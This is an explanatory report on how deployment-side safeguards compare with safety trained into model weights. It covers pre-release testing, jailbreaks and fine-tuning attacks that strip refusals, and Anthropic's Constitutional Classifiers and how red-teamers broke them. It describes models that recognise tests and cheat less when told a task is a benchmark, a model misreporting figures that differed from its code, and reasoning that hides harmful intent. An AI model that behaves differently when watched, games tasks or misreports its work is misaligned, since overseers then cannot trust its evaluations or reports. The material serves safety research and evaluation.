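# When deployment-side testing and monitoring can and cannot substitute for safety in the weights

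## The deployment settings and what a vendor controls in each

A large language model is a computer program that produces text and code. When connected to other software, it can also take actions such as sending a message or editing a file. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model without asking permission and change it by training it further. The vendor is the company that trains the model or offers it to users.

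A vendor can build safety into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. It can also put safeguards around the weights: tests before release, filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who the users are, bans, and, as a last resort, withdrawal of the model. Companies rely on these outer safeguards a good deal, partly because nobody yet knows how to train a model that is reliably safe. How much they can rely on them depends on where the model runs, because a filter on the vendor's server has no effect on a copy running on someone else's.

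The safeguards address two dangers. Misuse is harm a person causes with the model's help, such as breaking into a computer network. Misbehaviour is harm the model causes without being asked to, such as wiping a folder during a routine job. Researchers usually call this misalignment.

### What training puts into the weights

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and acquires most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model responds. Developers can train for safety at either stage.

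The most direct approach is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Developers use classifiers (models that label text as allowed or harmful) and keyword searches to find and remove, say, documents on weapons development. Filtering is attractive because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper interprets the experiments so far as showing that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and that it does little to prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, since biology that would help someone alter a pathogen helps vaccine researchers too. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this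 difficulty first. A user can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt.

In refusal training, which comes later, developers show the model examples of harmful requests being politely declined, or have people or another AI system score its answers and then train it towards the answers that score well. The model can still help with harmful requests, but it has learned not to when asked in certain ways. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) or a small amount of further training can therefore sometimes bring the ability back out.

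Developers use much the same methods to shape the model's aims, but here they want the model to pursue what its users intend when it works for hours with no one watching. The main difficulty is that training rewards what scores well, and a model may learn a similar goal that also scores well. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the field has no reliable way to measure whether this kind of training has worked.

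### What sits outside them

Tests before release protect people only indirectly, by showing the vendor what the model can do and how well the other safeguards work before it decides whether and how to release the model. The other outer safeguards operate while people are using the model. Classifiers read requests and replies and can block them. Probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations instead of its text, do a similar job with less computation. They count as outer safeguards because they are not part of the weights, although they need access to the model while it runs. Vendors back these up with human reviewers, records of what each account has asked for, identity checks, and special access tiers for people with a legitimate need for risky help.

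All of these need somebody to operate them. A refusal learned in training goes wherever the weights go.

### One request in four places

A company looking for security flaws in its own program and a criminal looking for them in someone else's could give a model identically worded requests.

On a closed API, requests go to servers that the vendor controls, so if the model doesn't refuse a harmful request, the vendor can still intervene in several ways. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an extra automated check that can run before the reply is sent. The check delays the reply, and sometimes the user gets none. The vendor can also act against the account. According to its developer guide, OpenAI sorts GPT-5 requests by risk, sends an error and a warning email to an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels, and cuts off access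 if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

Even here, the vendor often cannot tell who is making a request, because the person is using another company's app and the vendor knows only the app. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that app makers attach a stable identifier to each end user, so that it can block one person without blocking the others. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an entire organisation may temporarily lose access if it has not set up these identifiers.

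When a model is sold through a cloud reseller, the vendor's filters can still run, but the vendor may have no record of what a customer asked last week. Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers other companies' models, retains no customer data by default. In June 2026, Bedrock customers who wanted Claude Fable 5, then the newest model from the AI company Anthropic, had to decide whether to turn on a setting that shares data with the model's provider. InfoQ (2026) reported that some had turned it on for their whole account and advised them on how to reverse it.

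With a fine-tuning API, the customer first uploads training examples, the vendor trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that version. The vendor keeps the weights throughout. Microsoft screens the uploaded examples automatically, fails the training job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and evaluates the finished model for harmful replies before the customer can use it. After that, the request about security flaws follows the same path as on a closed API, but it reaches a model trained on the customer's examples.

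How much that matters is in dispute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) doubts that keeping weights private addresses the real weakness, citing an experiment in which ten adversarially designed examples, costing less than $0.20 to train on through OpenAI's service, compromised a model's safety training. The experiment shows that refusals are fragile in both settings, but the paper's conclusion goes too far, because a vendor with a fine-tuning API can still screen the data, filter the replies and close the account. It can do none of these once the weights have been downloaded. Some vendors are ending their fine-tuning services anyway. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, even its active fine-tuning customers can start no new jobs after January 6, 2027, though the models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

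On a phone, the app includes the weights and the phone does the computing. The request about security flaws never leaves the device unless the app reports it, and people usually run models locally for privacy or offline use. The vendor can build a filter into the app, and the phone's security makes the filter hard to tamper with. Updates arrive when the phone connects and the owner accepts them. A model on a hospital's own servers is in much the same position, except that the vendor relies on a contract instead of the phone's security to prevent tampering.

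Some designs would let the vendor keep some control. In a split deployment, part of the model stays on the vendor's server, so the device cannot run the model alone. Casper and colleagues note that the two parts have to exchange data for every piece of text the model generates, which slows it down, and that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. They also discuss tying a model to particular secure hardware, but think this could help only in niche uses.

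Once someone downloads open weights, the vendor no longer controls how the model runs, because requests run on a machine that the user owns or rents. The vendor may have published a filter alongside the model, but the user can leave it out. Refusal training still operates because it is in the weights, but someone can train it away and pass the altered copy to others who lack the skill to make one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release. But its chapter on mitigation also ranks the filtering of training data among the most durable defences available, which suggests that any safeguard the developer put into the weights still applies for as long as it resists removal.

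Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can filter, log and ban as a vendor would. But a user who dislikes the host's rules can move to another host or to a private machine.

### Four conditions for a substitute

An outside safeguard can stand in for safety in the weights only if the vendor

1. is in the path of every use,
2. sees enough to recognise harm,
3. acts before the harm happens, and
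4. can change or withdraw the model.

A vendor can meet all four conditions with a filter that misses half of what it should catch, so the filter's quality still has to be judged. But if one of the conditions fails, a better filter will not fix it.

Keeping a check in the path of every use is hard, because people who mean harm look for a route without one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* page shows that coverage can vary even within one company's service. The system it describes looks for agents that have misread their instructions. It covers requests through one of OpenAI's interfaces, but can stop a conversation automatically only if the customer uses certain features. It does not cover another interface, where other safety checks apply. Theft of the weights leaves a much larger gap, because the thief can run the model elsewhere even if the vendor screens every request to its own servers.

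What a vendor can detect depends partly on how long a span of traffic it can see. A single request for security flaws is ambiguous, but four hundred over a weekend, each aimed at a different hospital, are less so. Anthropic says it retains the traffic of its most capable models because its classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns, and attacks that try hundreds of small variations of one prompt, only by looking across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page requires retention for at least 30 days on every platform that offers those models. Anthropic has already had to make exceptions. Some eligible customers may use several of the models with no retention for a limited time, and a system that Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026 is meant to let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In both cases, automatic checks on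 individual requests continue, but Anthropic gives up or shares control of the data needed to detect patterns over time.

More data will not always reveal intent, because a company testing its own product may send as many requests as a criminal. Vendors therefore check who is sending the requests. OpenAI reviews applicants for its strongest cybersecurity models and says it ties each approval to a particular person or service, project and model.

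Whether a vendor acts in time depends on the kind of harm. If a single reply could reveal harmful information, the check has to come before the reply, because the information can't be taken back. If someone needs the model's help for weeks to run a fraud, banning them on the third day still prevents most of the damage. Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks through other software, are often closer to the first case. OpenAI warns that its misalignment monitoring runs alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. That is too late for a deletion or a bank transfer, so OpenAI also tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

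A vendor that serves a model from its own systems can change or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. After OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

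A more drastic case followed in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order on June 12 and responded by removing Fable 5 and its restricted sibling, Mythos 5, for all users. InfoQ reported that Anthropic also asked Amazon to cut off access on Bedrock. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order. It restored customer access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The episode shows that a vendor can withdraw a hosted model from customers everywhere at short notice, though it is not evidence that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Because withdrawing a model this way disrupts every customer, a vendor will hesitate to do it on a suspicion.

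### Who controls what

The table applies the four conditions to each setting. "Kept" means the vendor can operate the safeguard as designed, even if it catches little. "Weakened" means the safeguard covers only part of the model's use, or a user can get around it with some effort. "Lost" means the vendor cannot apply the safeguard, or anyone with the model can switch it off at will.

| Safeguard | Closed API | Fine-tuning API | On-device | Open weights | Stolen weights |
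|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Filters | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Lost | Lost |
| Account monitoring | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Bans | Kept | Kept | Weakened | Lost | Lost |
| Patches | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Lost | Lost |
| Withdrawal | Kept | Kept | Weakened | Lost | Lost |
| Trained-in safety | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |

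Pre-release tests are weaker in every setting except the closed API because a test result describes the system the vendor tested, and in the other settings people may end up using a different one. That could be a customer's tuned version, a copy without its filters, or a variant retrained for a purpose the vendor never considered. The vendor can test such variants too, but this is more expensive and the results are less certain.

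The fine-tuning column lists filters as "weakened" because a customer who shapes the model's replies can make them harder for a filter to recognise. Patches are also weaker there because improvements to the base model don't reach the versions that customers have already tuned, although improvements to the vendor's filter reach everyone at once.

A vendor can't monitor accounts when requests stay on the device. An app that reports usage would restore some monitoring but sacrifice some of the privacy that made running the model locally attractive. The other on-device entries depend on how hard the model files are to access. Once a device's owner extracts the weights, that copy belongs in the open-weights column.

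The columns for open and stolen weights match, but the situations differ. Anyone can get published weights, including researchers who look for the model's faults and companies that install the recommended filter and adopt new versions. Stolen weights go to a few people, probably capable ones, and the vendor may not know about the theft. A vendor that publishes can also prepare the weights first, while one that planned for a closed API may have left in knowledge that it would have removed before publication.

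Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats access as a spectrum with one sharp break, at the point where the public can download the weights. Until then, a developer can still update filters, revoke access, monitor usage and shut the system down. The table broadly matches this division, but on-device models are hard to place because the weights are stored on users' devices, though users aren't meant to reach them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so open releases can affect the security of closed models.

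A vendor can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Tse and colleagues conclude that the threshold for dangerous ability should be lower for a model meant for open release, because fewer safeguards stand between the ability and the harm. They also say a developer should consider releasing such a model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and an API, and became available for public download only after further safety evaluations. During the early stages, the developer still has the controls available for a closed model and can use them to learn how people try to misuse it.

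### When the model is the problem

The table is built on the assumption that the user is the adversary. That is correct for misuse, and the right-hand columns are so bleak because the person holding the weights wants the safeguards gone. When the model itself misbehaves, however, the person running it is usually a potential victim. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has good reason to keep monitoring it, since the firm's own files are at stake. Customers may therefore be able to run the filters and monitoring that the vendor no longer can, if they have the skill.

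Tse and colleagues leave loss of control, the extreme form of misbehaviour, out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. This is reasonable, but the lack of evidence is less reassuring for downloadable models than for models on an API, because developers cannot observe how downloaded copies behave.

Banning an account achieves little when its holder asked for nothing wrong, and OpenAI tells customers that a misalignment flag does not establish a violation by the user. Patching or withdrawing the model becomes more important in such cases, because every customer running the same weights may encounter the same fault. Monitoring also has to cover more than the request, which may be entirely innocent, because the warning signs may be in the model's written reasoning or its activations. The Frontier Model Forum considers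 activation probes promising for this reason, and cautions that models may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while concealing harmful intent.

A person planning misuse cannot affect how a model performs in the vendor's pre-release tests, but the model itself can. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use.

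## Testing a model before release and what the results prove

For a model whose weights will be public, tests before release are the only safeguard outside the weights that the vendor controls. For a model served through a closed API, these tests show how much safety will depend on filters and monitoring. Testers follow much the same procedure in both cases. They name a specific harm, choose which version of the system to test, get the model to perform at its best, attack the safeguards, and report the uncertainty. A mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look safe.

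Testers have to define a harm specifically enough to measure it. "Helps with cybercrime" is too vague, but a tester can count how often a model breaks into a fully updated test server without human help. The type of harm also determines the test. To test for misuse, the tester poses as a criminal and tries to get the model to help. To test for misbehaviour, the tester gives the model ordinary work and watches for things nobody asked it to do.

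### Testing what people can reach

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A test of Fable therefore reveals little about what an approved Mythos customer could do, and a test of Mythos overstates what the public can do with Fable. Neither test is enough to assess the risk from theft, because a thief could also retrain the model.

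The general rule is to test the strongest version of the model that people with access could reach or make. For a closed API, that is the model with its filters on and its tools connected. For a fine-tuning API, it includes customers' tuned versions, which need separate tests. If the model runs on a phone, it includes a copy whose owner has bypassed the app's filter. For open weights, it is a copy that a capable group has retrained for harm, which is why OpenAI tried malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss before releasing it.

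Smaller differences matter too. *Safety Under Scaffolding (2026)* found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple choice and open-ended answers, and that the result from one format does not predict the size of the gap. It also tested scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. Scaffolds that preserved the content of a task changed safety little, but those that destroyed the task's structure sometimes lowered safety, by amounts that varied widely across six models. The paper recommends testing every kind of set-up that developers and their customers intend to use. This is expensive but seems justified given the size of these differences.

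### Why prompts give only a lower bound

A model that refuses every biology question scores the same as one that knows no biology, but only the second is still harmless after a jailbreak. To measure ability, a tester therefore has to get past the refusals and give the model good tools, good instructions and several attempts. In a separate test, a red team (people who play the attacker) measures how hard the safeguards are to get around by attacking the refusals and, on a closed API, the classifiers.

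Red-teaming proves that a model's worst behaviour is at least as bad as what the testers elicited, but not that nothing worse exists, because nobody can try every prompt. There are more possible prompts of just 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) than particles in the known universe.

Testers can learn more by altering the model itself. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared such tests with prompt-only tests on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose chosen knowledge, here biology with dangerous uses. They saved versions at several points in training and added one from another team, for a total of 65 models. They then ran five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or internal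 activations, and measured how many multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology each model got right.

The original model scored 70%. The unlearning method that best balanced removing hazardous knowledge with preserving usefulness lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a tester who tried only prompt attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

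Brief further training recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, contributed and kept secret from most of the team, on 60 of the 65. One unlearning method resisted tampering much better, with a worst score of 36%, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently. Nine further models, most trained to refuse harmful requests, gave similar results, but nine is too few to show whether the success of tampering predicts the success of prompt attacks.

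For a model that people can download, tampering tests measure the threat directly, but Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include them. On a closed API, where users can't touch the weights, tampering is more of a stress test that goes beyond what users can do. A high score after tampering means that the ability is still in the model and that some future jailbreak may reach it. The score is a cautious estimate of what a jailbreak could recover, though the handful of exceptions show that it isn't a true upper bound. It may also be too cautious, since users may never find a prompt that gets the model back to 66%. All the evidence comes from one small model, and much larger ones may behave differently.

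Tampering tests needed less computation than the best prompt attacks, but they require access to the weights, so outside evaluators of a closed model depend on the vendor's cooperation. *TamperBench (2026)* has since collected many such attacks and defences in one toolkit. It measures the model's remaining general ability as well as its harmfulness, which matters because an attack that removes refusals but also ruins the model's general ability poses little threat.

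### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and a tester draws *n* requests independently from the traffic it will face. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

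If a model passes 300 trials without a failure, the result supports a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. Supporting a claim of less than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so the tester then needs around 470,000 trials to make the same claim. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a service that handles ten million requests a day would have about a hundred failures a day, which may be tolerable if they are rude replies but not if they are deleted databases.

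The arithmetic holds only if the tester notices every failure. If the grader (usually another model) catches half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The trials must also be independent. Running 300 prompts a thousand times each produces 300,000 results, but they are mostly evidence about those 300 prompts.

Even a company with enormous traffic can't reliably detect or rule out very rare failures before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 conversations with no such misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not show up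 in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%, and ruling it out would take thirty million conversations without a failure.

The bound does not hold for an adversary, because it describes the average failure rate over requests like those in the test, and an attacker looks for requests unlike them. If one random prompt in a trillion is a working jailbreak, a test of 300,000 prompts will almost certainly contain no jailbreaks, and its conclusion will be right for ordinary users. But an attacker adjusts each attempt based on the last reply, and can reuse a successful prompt or share it. The failure rate on that attacker's requests may then be close to 100%.

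The same thing can happen without an attacker, if the model reacts to some cue that is rare in tests and common in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation (2026)* formalizes this argument. Suppose the cue appears in one test prompt in a million and one real request in ten, and the model fails whenever the cue is present. A test with 300,000 prompts has a 74% chance of missing the cue entirely. In that case, the tester would report a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 1 in 10.

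Instead of a failure rate, a vendor should report how many people attacked the system in adversarial tests, for how long, with what skills and access, and what they obtained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly, and that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low. If twenty experts fail after a thousand hours, that is decent evidence that a less skilled person working for a weekend will fail too, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence agency will fail.

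### Models that recognise tests

The most worrying cue is any sign that the model is being tested. If a model can tell that it's in a test and behaves better there than elsewhere, running more trials will only make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Models can often tell a test transcript from a real one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. It scored their answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed families the newest release scored highest. The exact figures depend on the transcripts used. The model that wrote a real transcript affected how test-like it looked, and the transcripts came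 from public sources that may not resemble any vendor's traffic.

The difference was starker at OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the test transcripts were identifiable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. A model can also register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* trained probes on the internal activations of six models, and the probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all of them.

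None of this shows that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence for that is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice reported an experiment with a task that tends to elicit cheating. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs instead of 57%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, though, a tester who included that sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating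 rate by a factor of about five.

Anthropic's own figures also suggest this, but they are hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes audits from the company's system card for Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internals. In 43% of the transcripts, the investigation linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card hardly estimates how much this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters because a model may behave well when it thinks it is being observed, or badly when it concludes that nothing in a simulation can cause real harm. Without knowing which, a reader can't correct for the effect by adding a safety margin.

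Developers with access to a model's weights can suppress its internal signal of test awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic also encourages its models to act the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. Li and colleagues want developers to publish how recognisable a test is alongside its results. *The Evaluation Differential (2026)* argues that developers should narrow their safety claims once they know a model behaves differently in tests and in deployment, whatever the cause of the difference.

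OpenAI responded by building a test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. On all three of their measures of test awareness, the rates in this test were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. For types of misbehaviour whose real frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Where they could compare it with OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%.

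The simulation was weaker at estimating how often behaviors would occur. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher, mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one.

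The method works best for vendors that run their own service, because they have records of users' conversations. A developer that only publishes weights has no such records, but public conversations can partly replace them. With a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average prediction was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Neither source covers what people will try once a model has new abilities. Past conversations are also poor evidence of what determined attackers will do, so developers still need red-teaming.

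### Signs of a misleading result, and when to test again

A sound result stays about the same when the tester works harder or changes something that shouldn't matter. If the budget runs out while the attack success rate is still rising each week, the final figure mostly reflects the budget. If a better tool lets the model finish tasks it used to fail, the earlier score reflected the old tool's limits. The wording of the prompt can matter as much. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was a question.

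Testers can look for these signs with little extra work by repeating a sample of trials with twice the effort, in another format, or with a sentence telling the model that the trial is a test. They should also check the grader. Fable 5.2 reported numbers that differed from those in its code, but its accounts of its work seemed so honest when peralice first read them that the grader appeared to be wrongly flagging cheating.

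A result also goes out of date. A vendor should test again when:

- the weights, filters or standing instructions change;
- the model gets new tools or permissions, or works for longer without supervision;
- a new group of users gets access, or the vendor relaxes a restriction;
- someone publishes an attack that works on a similar model;
- real use turns up a failure that the tests missed.

Incidents during testing can also change a vendor's estimate of the risk its models pose. In the 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

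Testing only at each release may not be enough. In OpenAI's data, the frequency of a typical type of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A vendor with a closed API can rerun its tests every month and patch what it finds, while one that has published the weights can still rerun the tests but can only warn people about the results. Before publishing weights, a vendor therefore has to allow for what people may be able to make them do years later with better tools and cheaper training.

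## Filtering requests and replies on a closed API

A vendor with a closed API can check every request and reply. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google and the developer Reflection AI have described filters for cybersecurity.

### From written rules to a blocked reply

A filter of this kind starts as a list of rules in plain language, called a "constitution". In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. The full research paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), stresses that the rules must spell out what is permitted as well as what is forbidden, because otherwise the filter refuses too many harmless requests.

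The vendor then needs labelled examples to train the classifier. Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write requests in every category of the rules, with harmful and harmless replies. They produced more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless requests from contractors. When a new threat appears, the vendor can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the model it guards.

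The first generation had two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned for this job. The input classifier reads the request. Checking the reply is harder because users expect to see text as the model writes it. The output classifier therefore gives a new score after every token, predicting whether the finished reply would be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the score passes a threshold.

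Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more innocent users. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrongful refusals on public datasets of conversations and test prompts below fixed limits.

### The first generation

The best-known results come from two different systems, and running them together makes the filter look better than it was.

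Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the first system, a prototype, to answer ten forbidden questions with a single method, known as a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, so it was impractical as a product.

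Anthropic then built a more usable version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The filter reduced the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the sample of 5,000 conversations was too small to distinguish the increase in refusals from zero. These are good results, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks were against the prototype, not this version.

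The system did worse in a public contest in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four people had answers to all eight questions, one of them through a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier for attackers than real life. An automatic grader told contestants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have repaired them as attacks came in.

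Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. The most successful participant against the prototype got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If the chance of getting full detail on any one step is 60%, the chance of getting it on every step of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real protection is weaker than this, because the steps aren't independent and a partial answer may be enough for someone with a good textbook.

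One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. A red team therefore has to attack the whole deployed system, including the code that acts on the classifier's score.

### Reading the whole exchange for less money

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) found attacks that got past the older pair of classifiers because one judged only the request and the other only the reply. A reply can look harmless unless it is read with the request. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the request. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

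To reduce the cost, they put a probe in front of it. As the guarded model processes each token, it produces a long list of internal numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score at token *t* = **w** · **a**ₜ + *b*

Here **a**ₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and the weights **w** and the constant *b* are learned in training. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the exchange classifier. If the average passes a threshold, the classifier scores the conversation. The final decision combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The combination works better than either one alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

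A probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe can also be wrong fairly often, because the traffic it flags goes to a second stage instead of being blocked outright. It flagged about 5.5% of real traffic, and most of those users still got their replies.

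The table compares the tested systems. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious flaws found | Red-teaming attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
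| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last row is the 2026 production system. Its fortyfold cut in compute is relative to the exchange classifier in the second row; relative to the older pair, the cut is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, so compute is no longer much of a reason to go without a filter.

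The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the 0.38% is based on about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older pair and ran it on real traffic, it refused 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one serious flaw, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. A single flaw gives only a very rough estimate of the discovery rate. If the new system were exactly as weak as the old pair, 198,000 attempts would turn up three or four serious flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is certainly much cheaper and probably more robust, but the red-teaming doesn't show how much more robust it is.

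Skilled attackers have broken systems closely related to it. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for a deployed version of Constitutional Classifiers and for the input classifier that OpenAI used with GPT-5. After the US order to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any current model, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The evidence behind that order was a narrow jailbreak, which by Anthropic's account revealed nothing that other public models couldn't do. These filters make attacks harder, and a vendor has to judge whether they make them hard enough for the people it is worried about.

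### Probes for cybersecurity

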